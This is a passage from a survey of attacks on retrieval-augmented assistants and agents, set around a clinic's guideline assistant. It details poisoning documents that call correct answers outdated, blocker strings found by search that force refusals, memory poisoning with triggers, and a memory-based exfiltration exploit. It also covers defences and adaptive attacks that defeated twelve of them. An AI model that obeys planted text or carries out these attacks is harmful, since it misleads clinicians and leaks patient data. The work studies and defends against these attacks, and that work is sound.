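The attack hardly affects other questions. The planted texts were retrieved for 0.3% of 1,000 unrelated questions and changed none of the answers. If a supplier planted texts in the clinics' guideline index to change the answer to one dosing question, the clinics could test the assistant on hundreds of other questions and notice nothing.

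### One document instead of five

An attacker may not be able to plant five texts for every question, and several similar texts are easier to notice than one. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how many genuine passages an attacker has to compete with by counting the relevant passages among the top five for 50 questions from Natural Questions. Most questions had fewer than three. Five planted texts would easily outnumber these, but one might not. When they limited PoisonedRAG to one text per question, its success rate was between 52% and 83%, depending on the model and the collection.

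The CorruptRAG attack uses one document written to counter the competing passages. It mentions the correct answer, describes it as outdated, and presents the attacker's answer as the latest finding. This exploits the often sensible habit of trusting the newer source when two disagree. The attacker has to know the correct answer, but can usually get it by asking the system beforehand. One variant uses a fixed template. In the other, a language model rewrites the template as ordinary prose, which is meant to affect answers to related questions too.

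CorruptRAG succeeded on 84% to 98% of questions across four OpenAI models and the same three collections. Defences against prompt injection barely affected it. On Natural Questions, a detector built on a language model caught 95% of planted instructions but only 10% of CorruptRAG's texts. In the CorruptRAG test, it wrongly flagged 20% of clean texts, twice the rate for poisoned ones. Adding a warning to the prompt reduced the success rate of planted instructions from 78% to 63% but left the template version of CorruptRAG at 94%.

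It's hard to see how training could fix this without causing problems elsewhere. Medical guidelines do go out of date, and an honest revision notice, like CorruptRAG's document, states that the old dose is wrong and gives a new one. The clinics want their assistant to accept honest notices. The two differ in who wrote them, which the assistant can't establish from the text alone.

*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) presents the false update as a story. The document gives the accepted answer, describes invented events that supposedly overturned it, and lists authorities said to endorse the false one. In one example, the question is who played Mr Willoughby in the 1995 film of *Sense and Sensibility*. The document credits Greg Wise, then states that newly catalogued studio contracts have corrected an old labelling error and that several film archives now name Hugh Grant. The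 model that writes the document also checks whether the document alone produces the false answer, and revises it if not.

ToxicRAG succeeded for 61% to 91% of questions on four small models, and matched or beat the best rival attack in all twelve comparisons, by up to 11 percentage points. This ranking deserves little weight because Lu and colleagues ran each comparison once and could not guarantee that the attacks were tested on the same questions. With the same model, retriever and reported settings, ToxicRAG scored 88% on Natural Questions in the main comparison and 71% in a later test. That 17-point difference exceeds its biggest lead over the best rival.

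The indexes were also tiny. The Natural Questions index held at most 127 clean passages, compared with 2.7 million in the full collection, so the tests are better evidence of what happens after retrieval than of whether a real system would retrieve the document.

The two papers also report different results for CorruptRAG. It succeeded for 28% to 77% of questions in Lu and colleagues' tests, compared with 84% to 98% in Zhang and colleagues'. The models may explain some of the difference, since Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's and Lu and colleagues used open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The retrievers and the scoring also differed. One planted document can change many answers, but neither range is a good basis for predicting the success rate in a particular product.

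Lu and colleagues found that with PoisonedRAG, a planted document came first in the search results for 90% of the Natural Questions, compared with 47% for ToxicRAG. Yet on one of the models, PoisonedRAG succeeded 32% of the time and ToxicRAG 88%. Once a document is among the five that the model reads, its content seems to matter more than its position. Lu and colleagues call this an association because they did not test the parts of the story separately.

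### Documents that stop an answer

An attacker may want the system to give no answer. A restaurant owner might want an AI summary to leave out bad reviews, or someone with a criminal record might want to stop the system from answering questions about it. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) calls this jamming, and calls a document planted for this purpose a blocker document. A refusal is harder to recognize as an attack than a false answer, because there is no claim to check and language models often decline to answer for other reasons.

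Like a PoisonedRAG text, a blocker has two parts and opens with the target question. Of the three ways Shafran and colleagues tried to write the rest, the simplest was an instruction to ignore the other passages and refuse to answer. This blocked up to 90% of questions but depends on the model following instructions in retrieved text. Asking GPT-4 to write a passage that would lead to a refusal worked less well.

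Their main method searched for a 50-token string by trial and error. The search starts with a meaningless string and picks one position at random. It tries 32 replacement tokens there, puts each version in the index and asks the system the question. It keeps the version whose answer comes closest in meaning to a refusal, then picks another position. The resulting text contains no instruction, and the attacker doesn't need to know which model or retriever the system uses.

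In tests on six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, this method blocked answers to between 28% and 73% of the questions that the system had previously answered, depending on the model, the collection and the type of refusal. The blocker was one of five passages, so the attacker didn't need to control most of them.

However, the search took an average of 160 rounds with 32 versions each, or about 5,000 edits and questions for each blocker. Few operators would re-index one person's document that often without noticing. The attacker also can't easily prepare the blocker on a different system, because blockers made for one model worked on at most 19% of questions with another. When Shafran and colleagues ran a shorter search directly against larger commercial models, they blocked three of ten questions on GPT-4o-mini, one of ten on GPT-4o and three of ten on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Those samples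 are too small to show whether larger models resist the attack better.

Models with higher scores on an existing safety benchmark were more vulnerable to jamming. This makes sense because such benchmarks partly reward a model for declining, and the blocker makes it decline a harmless question. For the clinics, this is a failure of availability. If the assistant won't answer a question about a drug interaction, the doctor may assume that the guidelines don't cover it.

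### Near misses and long contexts

Retrieved text can also do harm when nobody intends it. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added one irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic problems, such as a sentence about the age of one girl's father in a problem about the ages of two girls. Of the problems the models had originally solved, they could still solve no more than 18% whichever type of irrelevant sentence was added. This measure counts a problem as failed if the model gets any of its many variants wrong, and average accuracy fell much less. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant information helped, as did generating several solutions and taking the most common answer.

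In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024) gave models a document that contained the answer, along with others that did not. Documents that the retriever had ranked highly but that lacked the answer made the models less accurate. But in some arrangements, adding random documents improved accuracy by up to 35%.

Passages that are related to the question but don't answer it probably do more harm than unrelated ones, because they can contain something that looks like the answer. For example, if a doctor asks for the maximum dose of a drug in kidney failure, a passage about the same drug in liver failure may contain a believable dose. Retrieval also favours these passages because it selects for similarity to the question.

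Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, proposed a way to measure this. They give a model a question q and a single passage p that doesn't answer it, and tell the model to abstain if the passage doesn't contain the answer. The distracting effect is then

$$D(q, p) = 1 - P(\text{abstain} \mid q, p)$$

A passage scores near 0 if the model almost always recognises that it is useless, and near 1 if the model almost always tries to answer from it. *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (2025) reports that for over 60% of questions, at least one of the ten top-ranked passages was highly distracting. Better retrieval doesn't necessarily solve this, since a retriever that is better at finding relevant passages may also be better at finding passages that only seem relevant.

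Input length is a separate problem. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025), a report from the database company Chroma, tested 18 models on simple tasks and found that they became less reliable as the surrounding text grew, even though the tasks stayed the same. The models did worse when the question and the answer shared less wording, and worse again when the text included passages that resembled the answer but did not answer the question. In a test with long chat histories, they answered better from a few hundred relevant tokens than from the full history of about 113,000. Chroma has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells software for retrieving selected passages, but it published the code for repeating the tests.

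These findings conflict on whether unrelated text is harmless. *The Power of Noise* found that it sometimes helped, while Chroma found that longer inputs hurt performance in themselves. This could be because Cuconasu and colleagues added a modest number of documents to the prompts of small models from around 2023, whereas Chroma tested much larger models on inputs that were often far longer. The benefit of random documents may be specific to those small models or their prompts, so it would be unwise to build a product around it. Both studies found that near misses do harm, which makes that conclusion safer. All of these studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so the newest models may be harder to distract.

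The results also point to a drawback of one remedy for poisoning. Retrieving 50 passages instead of five makes it harder for a planted text to dominate, but it gives the model a longer context to read, with more related passages that don't contain the answer.

### Harmless documents and unsafe answers

Retrieval can also make a model's answers less safe. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, a Bloomberg study, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put more than 5,000 harmful questions to 11 models, with and without passages from Wikipedia. Most of the models gave unsafe answers more often with retrieval. For Llama-3-8B, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

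Unsafe answers became more common even when the retrieved passages were harmless, so dangerous information in the passages can't be the whole explanation. A likely reason is that developers mostly train models to refuse short, direct requests, and a request surrounded by encyclopedia text looks different. The instruction to answer from the documents may also make the task look like ordinary summarising.

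This is roughly the reverse of jamming, where a planted document makes a model refuse a harmless question. In both cases, the retrieved text changes whether the model answers. The Bloomberg result means that developers can't rely on safety tests of the model alone and must also test it with retrieval switched on.

### Filtering what the retriever returns

The simplest defences try to keep planted texts away from the model. Zou and colleagues tested several against PoisonedRAG, with poor results. Since the planted text contains the exact question, they had GPT-4 rephrase the user's question before the search. The attack's success rate fell only from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO, because rephrasing preserves the question's meaning and the search uses embeddings to match texts by meaning. Removing exact duplicates had no effect, because GPT-4 had worded each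 planted text differently.

They also tried filtering by perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. A filter strict enough to catch most of the planted texts also discarded many clean ones, which isn't surprising, since a language model wrote the planted texts. The method is more promising against Shafran and colleagues' blockers, because a string of tokens found by trial and error reads like nonsense.

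Other filters look for signs of how an attacker writes. *TrustRAG* (2025) groups the retrieved passages by their embeddings and treats an unusually tight cluster as suspicious. Five texts that promote the same false answer to the same question tend to have similar embeddings. A single document like CorruptRAG's doesn't form a cluster, so this step is less likely to catch it.

Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, score each passage separately. They noticed that PoisonedRAG's texts are packed with words from the question and the answer, because each text has to satisfy both conditions in a small space. Their filter first asks a small language model to answer the question from one passage. It then finds the words in the passage that closely match words in the question or that answer, and computes

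$$\text{Freq-Density} = \frac{\text{occurrences of the matching words in the passage}}{\text{number of different words in the passage}}$$

Suppose a planted text has 30 different words and the matching words occur 15 times, giving it a score of 0.5. An encyclopedia passage with 120 different words, in which the matching words occur 18 times, scores 0.15. With a threshold of 0.3, the filter would drop the planted text and keep the encyclopedia passage. The system retrieves more passages than it needs so that enough remain after filtering.

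The threshold is hard to choose because a low one discards good passages and a high one lets planted texts through. In a second version, the researchers therefore train a small classifier on several features, including perplexity and the probability of the small model's answer. They report accuracy close to that of the original system without poisoning.

However, they designed both versions to stop PoisonedRAG. A short, legitimate FAQ entry is also dense with words from the question and the answer. An attacker who knows about the filter could add padding, and the story in a ToxicRAG document, which can be up to 220 words long, may already act as padding.

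Another defence adds more correct information to the context. When Zhang and colleagues tested it, PoisonedRAG's success rate with one poisoned text fell from 69% to 14% on Natural Questions, but CorruptRAG still succeeded about 80% of the time. CorruptRAG's document describes the correct answer as outdated, so extra passages with that answer do relatively little to discredit the document.

### Answering from each passage, then voting

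CorruptRAG's document works by discrediting the other passages, which requires the model to read it alongside them. Xiang and colleagues proposed a defence, RobustRAG, that answers the question separately from each passage, or each small group of passages, and then combines the answers. A malicious passage can corrupt the answer based on it, but it can't affect the other answers.

The easiest case is a multiple-choice question settled by majority vote. Suppose the retriever returns ten passages and the model reads each one separately. Eight lead it to the right answer and two lead it to abstain. An attacker then replaces some of the passages with malicious ones that all favour the same wrong answer. In the worst case, every replaced passage is one of the eight. Replacing three leaves five votes for the right answer and three for the wrong one, so the right answer still wins. Replacing four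 gives a tie at four votes each, so the right answer is no longer guaranteed to win.

The general rule compares votes among the passages the attacker did not touch. If the attacker controls at most k′ passages, the leading answer is safe when

$$n_1 - n_2 > k'$$

where n₁ and n₂ are the untouched votes for the leading answer and the runner-up. With three replaced passages this is 5 − 0 > 3, which holds. With four it is 4 − 0 > 4, which doesn't.

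An attacker who can add passages but not alter existing ones may do less damage, because new passages push out the lowest-ranked ones. If the two abstaining passages rank lowest, four additions remove them and only two of the eight useful passages, so the right answer still wins by six votes to four.

Most questions aren't multiple choice, and a simple vote would count "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" as different answers. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each separate answer and counts each keyword once per answer, so that a malicious passage can't raise the count by repeating itself. It keeps the keywords whose count reaches

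$$\mu = \min(\alpha n, \beta)$$

where n is the number of answers that did not abstain, and α and β are settings. The model then answers the question again using only the surviving keywords, without seeing any passage. With α = 0.3, β = 3 and eight answers, a keyword needs a count of at least 2.4, which in practice means three. If six answers mention Everest and two malicious ones mention Fuji, only Everest survives.

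Keywords lose too much information when the answer is a paragraph, so RobustRAG instead computes next-token probabilities from each passage separately and adds them up at every token. Since a probability can't exceed 1, each malicious passage can add at most 1 to the total for any token. If the top two tokens' totals are too close, the system uses the token that the model would have chosen without retrieval.

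On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% of questions correctly when not under attack, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. The main tests allowed one malicious passage in ten. For 38% of the questions, Xiang and colleagues could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever the attacker wrote. When RobustRAG was tested against actual PoisonedRAG and prompt injection attacks, it reduced the attacks' success rates from over 90% to about 10%.

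The proof covers even attacks not yet invented, by an attacker who may know the model, the question and the full defence. But it assumes a limit on how many of the retrieved passages the attacker controls, and it can only help if useful passages outnumber malicious ones. Zhang and colleagues' count suggests that this condition is hard to meet. If only two of five passages support the right answer and an attacker replaces one of them, the vote is tied. This may partly explain why the proof covers only about half of the questions that RobustRAG gets right.

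Separating the passages can also make it harder to answer a question that needs facts from two of them. Larger groups help but leave fewer votes. Ten passages split into pairs give five votes, and two malicious passages in different pairs would corrupt two of the five.

The limit applies to passages, but an operator usually knows more about people and accounts. The long email in the EchoLeak attack was meant to split into many chunks, each of which could have had its own vote. An operator would need to record who wrote each passage and cap the votes per author. Even then, five genuine copies of an outdated guideline would outvote one copy of the new version. The vote also protects only the final answer. If an agent can call tools while it reads a single passage, an instruction in that passage could make it send an email before any votes are counted.

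## Training models and screening text against injected instructions (from 2024)

An injected instruction, unlike a false drug dose, is a request that the user never made. Developers therefore hoped that a model could learn which text to obey, or that a second model could catch malicious text before the first one read it. Both approaches did well against known attacks in 2024, but in October 2025 researchers showed that most of these results did not hold against attackers who adapted to the defenses.

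### Marking the untrusted text

The easiest defence to add changes only the prompt. The developer puts delimiters (distinctive strings of characters) around each retrieved passage and tells the model not to follow instructions between them. An attacker who guesses the closing delimiter can include it in a passage, so that the text after it appears to be outside the delimiters.

Spotlighting, which Microsoft researchers proposed in 2024, tries to give the model a continuous signal of which text is untrusted data. According to Han's summary in *The Envelope Layer* (2026), the developer can wrap the data in delimiters, tag it or encode it. Tagging can mean putting a special character between all the words of a passage, so that every part looks different from the user's request. Encoding converts the passage into a form that a capable model can still read but doesn't look like an ordinary command.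 A simpler method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, in case the model has lost track of it.

Han measured how much a plain warning label helps when one agent asks another to install a program that would later send out private files. Strong labels stating that the source was untrusted lowered the "semantic breach rate", the share of runs in which the model did not refuse outright, by 56 to 61 percentage points. Weakly worded labels lowered it only a quarter to a half as much. Strong labels helped less when the attacker added a line that made the message appear to come from the local user, but overall they were still better than no label.

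That is a large benefit for a few words of text. But a label is only another claim in ordinary language, so it works only if the model gives it more weight than the attacker's claim.

### Training on conflicting instructions

Developers can also train the model to respect such signals. OpenAI's 2024 instruction hierarchy ranks the system prompt highest, then the user's message, then text from tools and web pages. OpenAI built training examples in which instructions of different rank either are compatible or conflict.

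When higher- and lower-ranking instructions are compatible, the model should follow all of them. If the clinics' system prompt asks for answers in Spanish and a nurse asks for a leaflet about statins, the target answer is a leaflet in Spanish. When instructions conflict, the target is the answer the model would have given without the lower-ranking instruction. The training treats instructions inside web pages and tool results as conflicts, so the target answer ignores them.

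When developers train on such pairs by supervised learning, they minimise

$$L = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where x is the whole context, including the injection, y is the target answer, and θ stands for the model's parameters. The loss is low when the model gives the target answer a high probability.

StruQ, short for structured queries, is a 2024 method by Chen, Piet and colleagues. It uses the same kind of loss but also changes the input. Software outside the model puts the developer's instruction in one slot and the data in another, separates them with reserved tokens, and deletes any copies of those tokens from the data. The training set mixes normal examples with examples whose data contains an extra instruction. In both cases, the target is the answer to the developer's instruction.

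SecAlign, a later method by an overlapping group, gives the model two answers for each injected input. The preferred answer $y_w$ does the user's task, and the rejected answer $y_l$ obeys the injection. The training minimises

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

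Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from before this training, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the difference counts. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket becomes log 2 + log 2, or about 1.39, and with β at 0.1 the loss drops to about 0.63. StruQ's training directly rewards only the right answer, while SecAlign's also lowers the probability of the specific wrong answer that the attacker wants.

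These methods work best when nothing in the data should direct the model, as when it summarises a document. They are harder to apply to agents, because a user may ask an agent to follow the setup steps on a web page. An agent that ignored every instruction on the page would be safe but couldn't do what the user asked.

### Detectors and false alarms

A detector is a separate classifier that checks a passage before it reaches the main model, or checks the main model's output. It scores the text, and software blocks the text if the score passes a threshold. Many detectors are small language models of an older type called BERT, trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. Operators can add a detector without changing the main model. Microsoft uses its detector, Prompt Shields, alongside spotlighting, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

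Malicious passages are rare, so even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose the clinics' assistant reads 100,000 passages a day, of which 10 are malicious. The detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The share of its alarms that are real is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 10}{0.95 \times 10 + 0.01 \times 99{,}990} = \frac{9.5}{1{,}009.4} \approx 0.94\%$$

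If the software drops everything the detector flags, the doctors lose about 1,000 harmless passages a day, some of which they may need. If a person spends one minute checking each alarm instead, the checks take almost 17 hours a day and find nine or ten attacks. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one harmless passage in 10,500. Even then, it would miss an attack every two days on average.

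A second detector could check what the first one flags. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, about nine real attacks and ten false alarms would remain. In practice the two would probably make similar mistakes, since both may flag a hospital memo full of orders to staff. A detector given only the passage also lacks the user's request, so it can't determine whether an instruction to forward a file is part of the job.

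Two other defences test how text affects a model instead of judging its wording. DataSentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the passage. If the model fails to repeat the key, it has probably followed instructions in the passage, and the software flags the passage. MELON runs the agent twice, once with the user's request and once with a neutral request to summarise the tool results. If both runs produce the same tool call, the call probably came from the tool results.

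### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Developers usually tested such defences against a fixed set of known attacks, or with general attack software not adapted to the defence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argued that these tests reveal little. Security engineers normally assume that the attacker knows how a system works and has time to prepare. Research on image classifiers had already shown the need for this assumption, since slight variations on known attacks often defeated published defences.

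The group attacked each of 12 defences with an adaptive attack, which is one designed with knowledge of the defence. In the automated attacks, software repeatedly proposed texts, scored how well they worked and used the promising ones to propose more. Some of these attacks used a language model that learned from its scores, while others used a search that mutated earlier attempts or an optimiser with access to the target model's internals. The group also held an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to get past the defences by hand.

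| Defence | What it does | Adaptive attack's success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting; prompt sandwiching | Mark the data; repeat the user's request | Above 95% for both |
| StruQ | Trains on data with injected instructions | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains on preferred and rejected answers | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detect suspicious text | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Detects suspicious text | 71% |
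| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a secret key comes back | Every case tested |
| MELON | Compares tool calls in two runs | 76%, or 95% for an attacker who knew the design |
| RPO | Adds a prompt optimised against jailbreaks | 96% to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains against jailbreaks | 100% |

In earlier tests with AgentDojo's fixed attacks, spotlighting and sandwiching kept attack success rates as low as 1%. The reported rate for Meta SecAlign, a 2025 version of SecAlign, was 2% on the same benchmark. Data Sentinel reportedly missed almost no attacks, even in tests with some adaptive ones. These results were accurate for the attacks tested but gave little indication of how the defenses would perform against new ones.

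Nasr and colleagues measured these success rates after an extensive search, deliberately without a tight limit on computing power, so the results don't mean that 95 of every 100 malicious emails would succeed against spotlighting. When they attacked detectors, their search also used the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which a stranger emailing the clinics would not see. The rates also come from different models and benchmarks, so PIGuard's 71% doesn't show that it is the best of the 12.

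The human competition partly addresses the objection about access, because the participants had only limited information and feedback. When the researchers compared the participants with the automated search on a selected set of scenarios, the participants together succeeded every time and the search succeeded 69% of the time. A real attacker needs only one working attack, and the participants found 265 against spotlighting, 178 against sandwiching and 69 against MELON. These figures are counts, not success rates.

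Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks, which make up most of what Google found on the open web, but they object to treating a detector as the main protection. Adding more detectors didn't solve the problem in their tests. A detector has even fewer signs of an attack to find in text that becomes harmful only when an agent recalls it in a later session.

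### Training against an attacker that learns

Some of the people who built these defences also helped break them. Sitawarin, a co-author of StruQ, built the search attack, and Schulhoff, whom Nasr and colleagues cite for prompt sandwiching, helped organise the human competition. Other authors worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so these developers of the leading models had good reason to take the result seriously.

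The paper also left one way open for training. With image classifiers, training on a fixed set of attacks had failed, but training worked better when software searched for new attacks against the current version of the model at every stage. In symbols, the developer looks for parameters θ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{a \in A} L(\theta; x, a)\right]$$

where a is an attack from the set A, x is an ordinary task, and L is high when the attack succeeds. StruQ's training uses attacks prepared in advance, which replaces the inner maximum with a fixed sample. Even the full version protects only against attacks similar to those in A, and the set of all possible English texts is far larger and less orderly than the set of small changes to an image.

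OpenAI's later work in this direction includes *GPT-Red* (July 2026), which describes a model trained to attack OpenAI's other models, with self-play to improve both the attacker and its targets. The attacker looks for weaknesses, the developers train the target on what it finds, and the attacker then has to find new ones. One reason OpenAI gives for this work is that its latest models had already "saturated" the commonly used robustness tests, scoring too near the top for the tests to be informative.

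In an external test from the same month, however, attacks by Gray Swan, a security company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 20% of cases when allowed 15 attempts. A model can evidently reach the top of the standard tests and still be fairly easy to attack, roughly as Nasr and colleagues had warned.

### One attempt or a hundred

PYMNTS treats a 1% success rate against an Anthropic model as a meaningful risk and not as a solved problem. The reason becomes clear when the attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

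$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If p is 1% and an attacker sends the clinics' inbox 100 emails, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The chance stays about 63% whenever the number of attempts is about 1/p, so the attacker would need 500 emails for the same chance if p fell to 0.2%. That is a real improvement, but 500 emails are still easy to send.

Real attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test in which strong attacks on this Anthropic model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the expected rates would have been 38% with ten and over 99% with 100.

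This is probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose 5% of attempts succeed in a fifth of situations and none succeed in the rest, so the average rate is 1%. After 100 attempts in each situation, attackers will have succeeded in only about 20% of them. The formula therefore usually overestimates the risk across a whole range of tasks, but it may underestimate the risk to the clinics if their assistant is in the vulnerable fifth. Attackers who learn from their failures can also succeed more often than repeated blind attempts would suggest.

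### Rates in the 2026 system cards

A system card is a company's report on how it tested a model. VentureBeat reports that the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 broke down injection success rates by type of task, number of attempts and whether extra safeguards were on. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

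A single success rate for a model hides this variation, and the rate also depends on the attacker. Although Claude Opus 4.8 is a newer model, an adaptive attack tool from Gray Swan succeeded against it in a coding environment on 7.03% of single attempts, or 2.09% with safeguards, according to VentureBeat's report on the model's card. A stronger attack or a less constrained environment seems a more likely explanation than the model having become worse at coding securely.

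Comparisons within one test are safer. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results on Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5. The lower rows of this table come from Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of models launched in December.

| Model | Test | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
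| Claude Opus 5 | Opus 5 card, July 2026 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Opus 5 card | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 card | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Opus 5 card | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Opus 5 card | 20.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Tracker, December 2026 | 2.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | Tracker | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | Tracker | 94.3% |

The tracker's figures for Gemini and Nemotron come from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, and the one for Kimi comes from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. iAfrica also reports that Anthropic's models came close behind Google's. The attacks in July and December may not have been the same, so the small difference between Opus 5 and Gemini 4 Argon doesn't mean much, but the difference between 2.3% and 94.3% is large enough to matter. Clinics that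 host an open model themselves, perhaps to keep patient data on their own servers, could end up with an assistant that is much easier to hijack.

Anthropic chose which results to put in its own card, but the benchmark came from outside the company. Gray Swan (2026) states that it funds its public evaluations itself and keeps full control over the findings. It also tests models privately for AI companies and developed 12 of the tracker's benchmarks with Nvidia, so it isn't fully independent of the industry. The poor result for Nvidia's model is some evidence that this partnership didn't bias the findings in Nvidia's favor.

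OpenAI's more recent figures use another measure. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports from OpenAI's October update that the model scored 99.99% for robustness to direct injection and 97.13% for indirect injection. The remaining 2.87% isn't comparable with the table's rates, which measure success within 15 attempts, and the test was OpenAI's own. The gap between the two scores is more informative because it shows that the remaining weakness was in text the model reads on someone's behalf, which is most of what a retrieval-augmented agent reads.

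### Whether the flaw can be removed

The laboratories have a good case that training works better than it did. On the same benchmark, Anthropic reduced the success rate of a single attack attempt from 0.5% for Opus 4.8 to 0.2% for Opus 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* also reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of what the model will encounter, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Attackers don't choose their targets at random, so a determined attacker could succeed more often.

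David C, however, argued in a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that the vulnerability to prompt injection may never be fully removed. OpenAI acknowledged much the same that month, according to The Decoder. Training makes a language model less likely to obey injected instructions, but it gives no guarantee like the one parameterised queries give against SQL injection.

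These two positions conflict less than they appear to. A drop from 5.5% to 2.0% is progress, but the rate is still not zero. Nasr and colleagues similarly argue that no experiment can prove a defence robust, since it can only show that serious attempts to break the defence failed. Low attack rates alone can't refute the Centre's view, but a model whose design, and not only its training, kept data from acting as instructions would challenge it.

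What the models have learned is also still in dispute. They may have become better at telling who wrote a piece of text, or only at recognising requests that look suspicious. The second would explain good scores on tests full of suspicious requests, but would protect less against an email that reads like normal office business. If models could reliably identify the source of a text, its style should matter much less. Ye and colleagues found that imitating the style of a role could override its markers, which favours the second explanation for the models they studied. Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, warned in December that attackers now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions, iAfrica reports.

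"Never" may be too strong, since most of the evidence comes from models of a single general design. But operators have to choose a system now, and Dehghantanha advises them to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. A well-trained model is therefore still worth having for the clinics, but it would be unwise to let it alone decide whether patient records are sent outside them.

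## Attacks stored in memory that act in later sessions (from 2024)

Each new session starts with a fresh context window, but an injection saved in an agent's memory can carry over into it. Greshake and colleagues showed this in 2023, when their test application saved an injection in its notes and read it again later, but long-term memory was still unusual in products. Early tests covered only single sessions. AgentDojo, for example, checks only what the agent has done by the end of one task.

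In memory poisoning, an attacker causes an agent to store content that steers it in later sessions. Suppose the clinics' assistant reads an email claiming that a laboratory has a new address for test results. If it stores the claim, it may send results to that address for months, even in sessions where nobody opens the email. The attacker needs to succeed only once and doesn't have to be active when the memory takes effect.

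### From database access to ordinary questions

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) assumed that the attacker could write directly into the agent's memory. The attacker plants a few records and uses software to find a trigger, a short string of words. Adding the trigger to any request gives that request an embedding close to the planted records and far from ordinary requests. The request then retrieves the planted records, while requests without the trigger work normally, so routine testing is unlikely to reveal the attack. One target was a driving agent, and the planted records could make it stop abruptly. Chen and colleagues reported an average success rate above 80% with less than 0.1% of the memory poisoned.

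The AgentPoison result left some doubt about ordinary products, because an attacker who can edit an agent's database already has a lot of power. In May 2024, two months before AgentPoison appeared, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had shown that outsiders could write to ChatGPT's new memory without that access. When a user asked ChatGPT to read a web page or document, text in that page or document could make it save false facts about the user. In September, he used this method to store an instruction that made the Mac app send each later message and reply to his server, hidden in the address of an image. OpenAI blocked this way of sending data out, but outside text could still create memories.

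In February 2025 Rehberger used a similar attack on Google's Gemini. In his document, he instructed Gemini to save a memory when the user next typed a common word such as "yes", so that the save seemed to follow from the user's own message.

In MINJA, an attack that Dong, Xu and colleagues published in 2025, the attacker is an ordinary user of an agent whose memory several people share. The attacker only asks questions, and needs no database access or malicious document. Each question includes extra reasoning steps that connect something a victim might ask to a wrong answer. The agent works through the steps and stores the question and solution as an example for later use. The attacker repeats this with less and less of the extra text, until the stored record looks like a normal query but still contains the bad reasoning. In the clinics, a receptionist could plant such a record, and the agent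 could then retrieve it when a doctor asks a similar question.

### Four ways into memory

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four channels through which an agent writes to its long-term memory, which differ in what starts the write and what determines its content.

| Channel | What starts the write | What determines the content | How an attacker could use it in the clinics |
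|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | An instruction to remember something | The instruction itself | An email tells the assistant to remember a new address |
| Standing policy | Anything the agent reads while its system prompt tells it to save useful information | The model's judgement of what is useful | A supplier's document states a false ordering rule as fact |
| Summarisation | A full context window or the end of a session | The model's summary | Several passages repeat the same false claim |
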